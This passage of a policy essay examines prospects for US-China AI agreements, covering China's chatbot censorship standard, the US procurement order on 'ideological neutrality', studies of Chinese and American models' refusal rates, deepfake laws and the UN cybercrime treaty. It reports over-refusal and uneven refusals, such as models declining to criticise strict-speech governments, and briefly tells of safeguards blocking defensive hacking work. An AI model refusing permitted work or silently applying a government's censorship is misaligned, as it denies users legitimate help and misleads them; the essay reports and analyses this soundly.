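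The fraud cooperation covers AI only because fraud is illegal whatever tools the scammer uses. The Commission reports that scammers use AI to clone relatives' voices, change their faces on video calls and write to many victims at once in fluent English. Traffickers took one Kenyan man to a compound in Burma, where he used ChatGPT to pose as a Texas rancher. Police who raid a compound like that stop the AI-written messages along with the rest. But neither the American announcement of the Dubai raid nor the Chinese ministry's July summary mentions AI, and in Shenzhen Xi raised the risks of AI as a separate subject.

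The obvious next step would be to add information from AI companies. OpenAI has already shut down accounts that Chinese-speaking scammers in Cambodia used to write romance scams and false job offers. Meta gave American investigators information for the Dubai case, though the announcement does not indicate whether the investigators passed any of it to the Chinese. If the two police forces agreed to exchange such reports about fraud, they could later do the same for gangs that attack hospitals and banks. Cooperation would be much easier when the suspects were in Dubai than when they were in Shanghai or Virginia and might work for the government.

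## Rules on what AI may say

American and Chinese police can arrest the same scammers because fraud is a crime in both countries. The two governments agree much less on political speech. A chatbot that argues for Taiwan's independence breaks the rules in China, while the US government would struggle to ban one from making the same argument. Negotiators could leave political speech out and deal only with harmful acts. That is probably the best approach, but it is difficult because in China one regulator and some of the same rules cover both terrorism and dissent.

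### How China controls chatbots

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued them with six other regulators in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), and they took effect that August. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve ideals, including prosperity and patriotism. The article also forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, or that harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the measures as an extension of China's older system of censorship, in which companies police their users under the CAC's supervision.

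The measures cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt those that the domestic public cannot use, according to the translation in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). A Chinese company may therefore offer foreigners a chatbot with fewer limits, at least under these rules.

If a public service could shape opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before release. In practice, this rule covers most popular chatbots. Pan and Xu cite CAC figures showing that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that the total had reached 611 services, plus 306 apps, by November 2025.

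A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 explains how to do the assessment. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei helped draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the text of the standard, sets out roughly these steps for a company with a new chatbot:

1. The company samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy".
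2. It compiles at least 10,000 keywords for detecting forbidden content and updates them every week.
3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers put at least 1,000 of these to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
4. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Testers try at least 300 of each kind. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.
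5. After release, it monitors what users type and suspends those who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

The 31 risks fall into five groups. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each risk in the other three. The last column shows the resulting totals.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, pornography | 400 |
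| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless medical answers | 40 |

Much of this would be uncontroversial elsewhere. *Translation Snapshot*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes some of the risks in a 2024 forerunner of the standard, such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, as widely recognised internationally. Only three of the 31 risks are clearly about protecting the state: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. But companies choose how to fill the rest of the 2,000 questions, and inspectors seem to care most about politics. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment finding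 that CAC audits focused strongly on how models answer politically sensitive questions.

A model must refuse some questions but answer others, including questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A company therefore cannot pass by blocking everything about Chinese politics, and has to teach the model to discuss these subjects acceptably. The 90% test also applies to what the model produces before any outside filter changes it. Official positions are therefore likely to be trained into the model and to remain there when a foreigner downloads it.

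The standard is formally voluntary, and a catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), classes it as "recommended". But regulators use it when they register services, so a company that ignores it may be unable to launch. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but regulators dropped them from the final text, according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. The final version relies on penalties in other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, and amendments to that law raised some of its fines from January 2026. The CAC can also shut a service down.

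### What the American government can demand

The First Amendment stops American officials from imposing anything similar on private companies. Since 1969 the Supreme Court has allowed the government to punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Most of what Beijing calls inciting subversion would be legal under that test. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death. Even so, courts would almost certainly strike down a law against chatbots that criticise the president, because it would punish a viewpoint.

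The US government has more freedom to set rules for AI that it buys. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order Trump signed in July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy and scientific inquiry. The second is "ideological neutrality", which means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025).

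The order advises federal officials to be "hesitant" about regulating how privately sold models work, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A company can still sell a model that fails both principles, but not to a federal agency. At the signing, however, Trump urged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism".

The White House budget director turned the order into purchasing rules in a December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Companies seeking contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according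 to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* criticizes the policy as too political. The order gives this some support, since it requires neutrality but uses diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of a problematic ideology. Singling out one side's ideas in this way may not be neutral. Hickok (2026) criticizes the policy as too weak because companies may evaluate themselves and existing contracts get little scrutiny. If Hickok is right, a company could satisfy the rules without changing its model much.

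American officials have also pressured companies by means other than purchasing. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general and now the FBI's co-deputy director, demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He argued that the answers might be a deceptive business practice. In December Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court, complaining in the order that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination could force models to give false answers. GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* predicted that the states would contest the order.

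So both governments apply values to what AI produces, but they have very different powers to enforce them.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Core socialist values | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality |
| Who must comply | Services open to the public in mainland China | Companies selling language models to federal agencies |
| Check before public release | Security assessment and filing | None |
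| Penalty | Fines or closure | Loss of a federal contract |

A Chinese company that fails may lose its home market. An American company that fails loses one customer, though a very large one.

### How often models refuse or repeat the official line

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing office, has published the best-known measurements of Chinese models' political answers. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives. The test had 190 questions, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. The rates were still fairly low. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the party's talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's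 *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. It found that the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores cannot be compared with those in the earlier report because the questions changed.

The strongest criticism of these evaluations is that the tester has a stake in the result. An American government office decided which Chinese positions were misleading, and some of the benchmarks in the DeepSeek evaluation are private, so its judgments are harder for outsiders to check. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI also did not report how often any model repeats the White House's talking points. These problems don't make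 the numbers wrong, and researchers outside government have found the same general pattern, but Beijing is unlikely to accept CAISI as a neutral judge of Chinese history.

In a peer-reviewed study published in February 2026, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations for each model. The questions came from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The American models refused less than 3% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

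Chinese law is a likely cause of the Chinese models' higher refusal rate, though Pan and Xu caution that they have not proved it. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on thirty less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just worse at answering. Switching to English reduced refusals, but by much less than the difference between the two countries' models, so Chinese-language training data cannot explain the whole gap. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect, but this adds only a little evidence because it is a single model and its developers have academic roots.

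The study's biggest weakness is its age. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, and three of the four Chinese models date from that year. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), an October study for the testing company Vals AI, found that newer models behave differently. Ozerov asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions in five languages. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. One would expect this if companies were training for a standard that penalises both forbidden answers and unnecessary refusals, although Ozerov did not test that explanation.

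A count of refusals would therefore miss much of the control in current models. But a count of answers that agree with Beijing depends on the grader's politics. Ozerov's measure includes answers that describe the Chinese government favourably "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", and a favourable answer can be accurate. He also found answers that did not favour Beijing. When asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and described the evidence. Chinese models were less favourable to Beijing in English than in Chinese, and generally less favourable when told that they were working in the United States.

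Beijing's influence also reaches American models. Waight and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that Chinese state media had entered AI training data. When they asked the same political questions in English and Chinese, Claude Opus's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88% of the time, and GPT-4o's was 84% of the time. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes that study and a report from the Oversight Board, the independent panel that reviews Meta's content decisions. The board tested ten models, nearly all American. On average, they refused 34% of requests to criticise the governments of countries with strict speech laws, such as China and Thailand, but 14% for freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five protest flyers requested against Trump and refused all five against Xi, although the testers were in Australia.

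Neither investigation found that Beijing had manipulated the American companies. But the Oversight Board's results suggest that models can apply a foreign government's speech rules even when no agreement requires it. A vague promise about "safe" AI could give companies another reason to let their models apply such rules.

### Whether negotiators can leave content aside

The argument for separating content from acts depends on why a rule forbids something. One test is whether the rule would also forbid the same kind of request from someone with opposite politics. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus would be as useful to a separatist as to a loyal party member, so a ban on providing them applies equally to both. Writing an essay for Taiwan's independence takes the same skills as writing one for unification, but Chinese rules forbid only the first. The American order would partly fail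 this test too, because it singles out one set of political ideas.

Rules against AI misuse have to cover words as well as deeds, because a model that helps a terrorist usually does so in words. American law already makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends or knows that the student will use it for violence. A law requiring every model to refuse questions about making such weapons would go further, because it would apply even though a company rarely knows what a user intends. American courts might object if the law also restricted ordinary scientific discussion, so a narrower list of forbidden help would be more likely to survive a challenge.

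#### The objection that China's rules are a package

In China, Article 4 of the Interim Measures covers both terrorism and subversion, and the CAC enforces it. The national standard also puts both in the same group of risks and the same bank of test questions. If Washington and Beijing agreed to recognise each other's safety tests for chatbots, the United States would be accepting as evidence of safety a test that a model could fail by writing sympathetically about Tibetan independence. Chinese officials could then truthfully tell a reluctant developer that even the United States recognised the standard.

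This is a good reason not to endorse a shared "safety" standard, but China's standard covers weapons less than the objection assumes. None of its 31 risks mentions hacking or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The closest are promoting terrorism or violence, endangering someone's health, and a catch-all for other illegal content. A company could write all 2,000 questions without asking about pathogens. China's guidance on weapons knowledge is in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. If the United States endorsed the standard, it would be accepting the censorship and getting little protection against weapons.

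#### The reply that an agreement can name acts

Negotiators can avoid the problem by naming the acts they want to prevent and leaving each country's domestic rules alone. China and the United States, despite their very different laws on speech, both belong to the 1970 treaty against hijacking aircraft, which does not require either to approve of the other's rules for the press. A commitment to prevent AI help with biological weapons would work the same way. It would not need the word "safety", whose Chinese equivalent also covers the security of party rule.

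Testers can also assess misuse separately from political speech. When CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it tested the model's answers to biology questions and to 30 malicious hacking requests, and its report has no section on party narratives. The model refused most of the hacking requests but none of ten tasks that required building working attacks on software. Chinese officials could dispute or repeat such a test without discussing political topics such as Tiananmen.

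China's system could help enforce a ban on acts of misuse. The CAC already requires companies to test models before release, and the standard calls for monthly updates to the banks of test questions. Beijing could require them to include questions about pathogens fairly quickly. The United States has no comparable testing requirement, so in this respect China could more easily carry out a promise to prevent AI from giving dangerous help.

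But the wording of a ban could raise the issue of content again, for example by covering help to "extremists" instead of help to anyone. The issue could also come up if American companies sent Chinese authorities reports about suspicious users, because the CAC might learn about dissidents as well as terrorists. The two sides would have to restrict such reports to the named acts, and American companies would have good reason to withhold users' identities unless there was strong evidence of a crime.

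Beijing would also want protection, because if it accepted CAISI's results on biology, American officials might present this as acceptance of everything else CAISI publishes. An agreement limited to acts would protect Beijing from that, just as it would protect Washington from endorsing censorship.

Some Americans would still object that leaving censorship out of an agreement amounts to tolerating it. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, lists DeepSeek's covert manipulation of information as a threat alongside data collection and security flaws. The committee has a point about exports, because Chinese models carry official positions to foreign users who may not notice them. CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, asked about sensitive subjects in other countries and found that Kimi switched to Chinese official messaging in about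 a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. But under an agreement on acts, Washington could still publish such findings and keep these models out of government offices. Refusing to agree on biological weapons until China gives up censorship would not protect free speech or public health.

China might still insist on rules about content, since its 2023 initiative on AI governance treats disinformation and interference in a country's internal affairs as misuse. But it has since published the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the September 2026 sentence on AI risks, which both leave out political speech. This suggests that it would not always insist on such rules.

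## Election interference, disinformation and deepfakes

Negotiators can easily leave political speech out of an agreement when the harmful act is growing a virus. This is harder when the act consists of words or pictures, as with a forged video of a candidate or a foreign state's fake social media accounts. China and the United States have similar rules on some of these cases, mainly those involving theft or sexual abuse. They agree on very little about content that challenges a government, and they disagreed about where to draw the line long before chatbots existed.

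### What the words mean in each country

Disinformation is false information spread to deceive. China uses the word both for a danger of AI and for American accusations about Chinese hacking. The Trump administration distrusts the word. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump signed an order accusing the previous government of using "disinformation" as a pretext to censor Americans. Three months later, the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. It would therefore be hard to win support in Washington for a joint promise to fight disinformation, whatever China meant by the word.

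Foreign interference is a state's covert or coercive attempt to influence another country's politics. Americans usually use the term only for secret or deceptive acts, while Beijing also applies it to open criticism, such as foreign governments' statements about Hong Kong. International law forbids coercive intervention, but states often ignore the rule. In a 2025 United Nations report, the International Law Commission says state practice is "rife with striking examples" of interventions that may be unlawful, including support for opposition parties.

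Subversion means undermining or overthrowing a government from within. China's criminal law punishes people who organise it and people who incite it by spreading rumours or slander. Incitement carries up to five years in prison, or more for ringleaders. In 2009 a Beijing court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to eleven years, largely for essays and a petition calling for constitutional democracy. The nearest American crime, seditious conspiracy, requires proof of an agreement to use force.

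A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, in which a person appears to do or say something they did not. Chinese regulators prefer "deep synthesis", which describes the technique and so also covers harmless AI-generated media. The main American federal law on the subject uses "digital forgery", and only for sexual images that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. Because only the American term describes a wrong, the two governments could easily misunderstand each other.

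### "Cybersecurity" and "information security"

In 1998 Russia proposed the first United Nations resolution on information technology and international security. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) quotes one of the threats that concerned Russia, the use of information "to undermine the political, economic and social system of other States". Russia, and later China, called the subject information security and believed a news article could threaten a state as much as a computer virus. American officials spoke of cybersecurity, meaning the protection of computers, networks and the data on them.

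In a 2004 reply to the UN Secretary-General, the United States objected that the treaty some states wanted would let a government ban any foreign information it considered politically, socially or culturally disruptive. It also argued that attacks on networks use similar methods and do similar damage whatever the attacker's motive, so states should concentrate on punishing attackers and repairing weak systems. This is an early version of the case for naming harmful acts and leaving opinions alone. In another reply, published by the United Nations (2011), the United States listed a responsibility to allow the free flow of information alongside the duty to fight terrorism.

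The two sides sometimes reached agreement by putting less in the text. According to Maurer (2011), the United States cast the only vote against Russia's annual resolution in a UN committee in October 2005, and China became a co-sponsor the following year. The United States also co-sponsored it in 2010. By then the text no longer included a request for states to work out definitions, and it referred to "international concepts" instead of the first version's "international principles".

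Persuading China to use the American term "cybersecurity" would not settle what the term covers. China's main law on the subject is already called the Cybersecurity Law in English, and it forbids people to use networks to incite subversion.

### Two drafts of a code of conduct

In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan asked the UN to consider a voluntary code, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (2011). One clause committed states that accepted it to cooperate against online crime and terrorism, and to help curb information that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or that "undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability". Under that wording, Beijing could have asked Washington to act against a Tibetan exile's website. The code also included a pledge not to use networks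 for hostile acts, so a state that wanted protection from hackers would have had to accept the rest.

The four governments submitted a revised code in January 2015, together with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. McKune's line-by-line comparison of the drafts shows three changes that matter here:

| Subject | 2011 draft | 2015 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Information that states should help curb | Incitement to terrorism, secession or extremism, and anything that undermines stability | Incitement to terrorism, separatism or extremism, and ethnic, racial or religious hatred |
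| Interference | No separate pledge | States will not use technology to interfere in each other's affairs with the aim of undermining stability |
| Freedom of information | Subject to national law | Subject to the restrictions that an international human rights treaty allows |

The change on stability was an improvement because it let a state promise not to run a campaign abroad without also promising to silence its own citizens. But the clause on separatism remained, and neither draft defined extremism.

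The new passage on rights concentrates on the restrictions the treaty permits, so McKune thinks the sponsors rewrote it to make their existing censorship look compatible with human rights law. Grigsby (2015), in *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction*, found nothing in the new draft meant to win over Western governments and thought its sponsors were appealing to developing countries. The General Assembly never adopted either draft.

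Some of the same ideas returned in 2018, in a resolution that Russia proposed and China supported. The UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2018) affirms in its preamble the "right and duty" of states to combat "false or distorted news" that could count as interference in their affairs. The numbered rules that follow include the 2015 norm against damaging critical infrastructure, which a US expert had helped write. The United States offered a competing resolution, and the Assembly approved both, as the Russian International Affairs Council describes. Washington voted against the Russian text. It had other complaints about the resolution, but the vote suggests that even a few words about false news might not be a harmless concession to Beijing.

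### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The General Assembly adopted a cybercrime treaty in December 2024, after five years of negotiations. Russia had started the process and wanted the treaty to cover extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities", according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. The adopted treaty names no political crimes. It covers hacking and fraud, and requires countries to outlaw child sexual abuse material, grooming children online, and publishing intimate images without consent. This is probably the best evidence that governments with very different laws on speech can agree on a list of acts to outlaw.

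According to the United Nations, 71 states and the European Union signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime at the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. China signed and the United States did not. A State Department spokesperson told The Record that Washington "continues to review the treaty". By October 2026 the treaty had 95 signatories, according to a Russian prosecution official quoted in Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026). It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, which may take some time. Vietnam was only the third country to ratify when it did so in April 2026, according to the Việt Nam News report *Việt Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*.

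Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other rights groups opposed the convention, mainly because its rules on evidence reach well beyond the crimes it names. Governments must help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. China's offence of inciting subversion qualifies. A government may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. That should protect a Chinese dissident whose emails are stored in California, but the protection is less certain if they are stored in a country that depends on Chinese loans.

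*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that governments also failed in January 2026 to agree on rules for outside groups at the UN Cybercrime Convention's meetings. Some proposals would limit what those groups could say about particular countries.

The UN Cybercrime Convention's list of crimes may also grow. The UN will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating an additional protocol, and Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees this as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information. An agreement between China and the United States could have the same two problems if it let either side request data about crimes not listed in the agreement, or left the list open to later additions.

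### Where the two countries' content rules overlap

Both countries punish people who make or share sexual images of children. Their laws overlap nearly completely when the child is real, but less so for AI images of children who do not exist, because the US Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on computer-generated images of this kind in 2002. American prosecutors can still bring many such cases under obscenity law.

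Sexual images of adults made or shared without consent are another area of overlap. In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish such images, whether real or AI-generated, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, announced in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) that it had begun to enforce this rule. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*.

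China bans pornography in general, and its civil code forbids infringing someone's rights by digitally faking their likeness. The two governments could agree that AI systems should not make sexual images of real people without their consent, even though US law allows such images when the person consents.

Some critics of the American law accept its purpose. TechYes' *Take it down act notice removal social media deepfake* (2026) reports that experts warn the removal rule could do little for victims and might make censorship easier. Platforms have two days to decide and face a large penalty, so they have reason to delete content before checking it. Trump added to the concern about censorship in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. The act covers only intimate images, so it gives him no power over ordinary insults.

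#### China's labelling rules

China's best-known rules on deepfakes apply to AI-generated content in general. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025, require a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata, which records its origin. The visible label can be as simple as the letters "AI", and it must stay on when a user downloads or copies the content. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025) adds that nobody may maliciously delete, forge or hide the labels, or give others tools to do so.

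Chinese companies complied quickly, at least on the surface. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) reports that Zhipu AI's chatbot began displaying an "AI-generated" notice and adding a disclaimer to text that users copied. The public had wanted some rule of this kind. In videos with a faked voice, Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, had seemed to complain about traffic and swear at people. The videos drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

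The American and Chinese rules address different problems. The Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without consent, so it applies to a real photograph that a former boyfriend posts but not to a fake speech by a senator. The Chinese measures require labels on AI-generated content, so they cover the fake speech as well as harmless images such as a drawing of a cat. A label does little for a victim in China, since a humiliating image is still humiliating when labeled as AI-generated.

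China and the United States could still cooperate in a modest way on labelling AI-generated content. California passed a law in 2024 that requires large AI companies to put hidden labels in the images, video and audio their systems make, so engineers in both countries are working on the same problem. If they used a common format, an American platform could recognise a video from a Chinese model. A common format would help little against criminals, who can strip out metadata or run an open-weight model that adds none.

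The Chinese scheme also lets a user ask a service to leave off the visible label, but the service must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. Americans should not copy this requirement, because the records could help the police find people who joke about Xi as well as fraudsters.

### Two questions for six cases

In the remaining cases, an agreement is likely only where negotiators can describe the harm without judging a political viewpoint and neither state wants to keep the option of causing that harm.

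| Case | Can they describe the harm without judging a viewpoint? | Does either state want to keep the option? | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caller with a cloned voice poses as a bank and takes a customer's savings | Yes | No | Good |
| Someone passes off a forged video of a candidate as real | Yes, if the rule exempts obvious parody | Probably, for use abroad | Fair, for a narrow promise |
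| A foreign state uses fake accounts to post true but selective stories | Yes, but only by forbidding the false identity | Yes, both | Poor |
| A writer calls for the overthrow of a government | No | Yes, as support for opponents abroad | None |
| An activist asks how to organise a street protest | No | Yes, as support for protesters abroad | None |
| A group plans to seize power unlawfully | Only if the plan involves force, threats or false vote counts | Possibly, abroad | Slim |

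The bank call is an easy case because it is theft, and American and Chinese police already work together against online fraud. A rule against stealing money from the public would pass the second question, but a rule against all impersonation would fail it because spies also impersonate people to obtain passwords.

#### The forged video

A forged recording misleads voters whichever candidate it harms. On the day of Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, a recording appeared in which the businessman Terry Gou, who had left the race, seemed to endorse another candidate. Microsoft judged that it was probably made with AI and attributed its spread to a group linked to the Chinese state. Eight days later, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. Regulators fined the American political consultant behind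 the calls $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges.

Parody makes a general ban on election deepfakes difficult. A man who had made a mock advertisement with Kamala Harris's cloned voice sued California over its law against deceptive election deepfakes. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of the law, which the judge thought probably violated the First Amendment. A promise that binds only the two governments would avoid this problem, because neither has a constitutional right to make fake videos of the other's politicians.

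China has no competitive national elections, so a promise that covered only candidates would mostly protect Americans. Extending it to cover forged videos of each other's leaders and officials would give Beijing something in return.

Xi's reported assurance to Biden in November 2023 is a partial precedent. According to CNN, Xi said China would not interfere in the 2024 presidential election. American intelligence officials later concluded that China was probably staying out of the presidential race but was trying to influence some races for Congress. If both reports are right, Beijing may have kept its promise while trying to influence races that the promise did not cover.

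#### The covert campaign of true stories

If the posts are true, the only wrong that both countries could name is that a state is pretending to be someone else. The United States has had a law based on this principle since 1938, which requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register and disclose the connection, whatever their message. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that accounts probably run from China had used ChatGPT to write posts on both sides of divisive American issues. A company can't identify such a campaign by the opinions in its posts, so it has to look for signs such as many accounts with one operator.

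But both governments seem to value these campaigns. Reuters reported in 2024 that Trump, in his first term, had authorised the CIA to use false identities on Chinese social media to spread unflattering stories about Xi's government. Former officials said the stories were based on fact. If the United States proposed a ban, it would be offering to give up a method that Trump had reportedly approved, and neither side could easily tell whether the other had stopped.

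#### Overthrow, protest and the seizure of power

A call to overthrow a government is a crime in China and usually lawful in the United States, so negotiators have little to discuss. A rule against advice on organising a protest would judge a viewpoint, even though the advice can look practical. A model might explain how to choose a route or treat the effects of tear gas, but a patriotic march also needs a route, and the advice is harmful only if one objects to the protest. Instructions for making petrol bombs are different, because the bombs injure people whatever the march is about.

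The plan to seize power is the hardest of the six. If army officers asked an AI system to help them arrest the legislature and take over the television stations, both countries would treat this as a grave crime, and one can describe it without asking what the officers believe. But each country would use its own law to decide what "unlawfully" means. In 2020, opposition politicians in Hong Kong held an unofficial primary as part of a plan to win a majority in the legislature and veto the budget, which could have forced the city's leader to resign. An American would call most of that plan an election campaign, but in November 2024 a Hong Kong court sentenced 45 people to between four and ten years in prison for conspiring to commit subversion.

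A narrower rule could cover only force, threats and the falsification of votes. Even then, Americans do not all agree about the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A jury convicted Stewart Rhodes, the leader of the Oath Keepers militia, of seditious conspiracy over the attack, and Trump commuted his 18-year sentence on returning to office. Negotiators would also have to decide whether the rule applied to a president or party leader who used force to stay in power, and neither government is likely to sign one that did. They would lose little by leaving this case out, since a ban on AI help with weapons and cyberattacks would already cover some of the most dangerous help that plotters could get.

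## Whether rivalry rules out an agreement

Even if negotiators left political speech out of an agreement, the two governments would still be competing to build the best AI. A pessimist can argue that this rivalry rules out any agreement worth having:

1. Each government wants its country to lead in AI.
2. Any restraint might cost it the lead.
3. Neither government trusts the other to comply.
4. So neither will bind itself.

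The argument that rivalry rules out an agreement is fairly strong when applied to a ban on the two states' own hacking, but weak when applied to a ban on helping terrorists. The two governments are about as ambitious and distrustful as its proponents assume. But some restraints would require them to give up much less than others, and rivals who distrust each other have made agreements before.

### What each government would give up

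The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a syndicated news report. Since 2017 China's government has aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

The race is also fairly close. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, notes that in July the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fourth among 189 models. American companies have since released stronger models, but a lead of a few months is small enough that either government might worry about losing ground if it delays.

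Some proposals would cause such a delay. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, wanted the September talks to begin discussing how to "pace the frontier", or moderate the speed of AI development. The leading country would give up part of its lead, and the other might use the time to catch up. The pessimist is right that a slowdown would be very hard to agree on.

Neither country would lose much commercial or military advantage by banning AI models from helping people make biological weapons. A model that refuses to help someone grow a dangerous virus can still write software, run a factory or design a missile.

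Safeguards can still drive customers away. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. The models' safeguards blocked the team, so it used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). These were hacking requests, where defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. In biology, however, some models already refuse nearly all dangerous requests while answering nearly all harmless ones, so a careful developer need not lose many customers.

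Limits on open-weight models would require a bigger sacrifice, especially from China. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all release the weights of their leading models, and Zhou presents this as the strategy that let them catch up. If an agreement made developers keep the weights of their most dangerous models private, the Chinese companies would have to change how they compete, while OpenAI and Anthropic could continue much as before.

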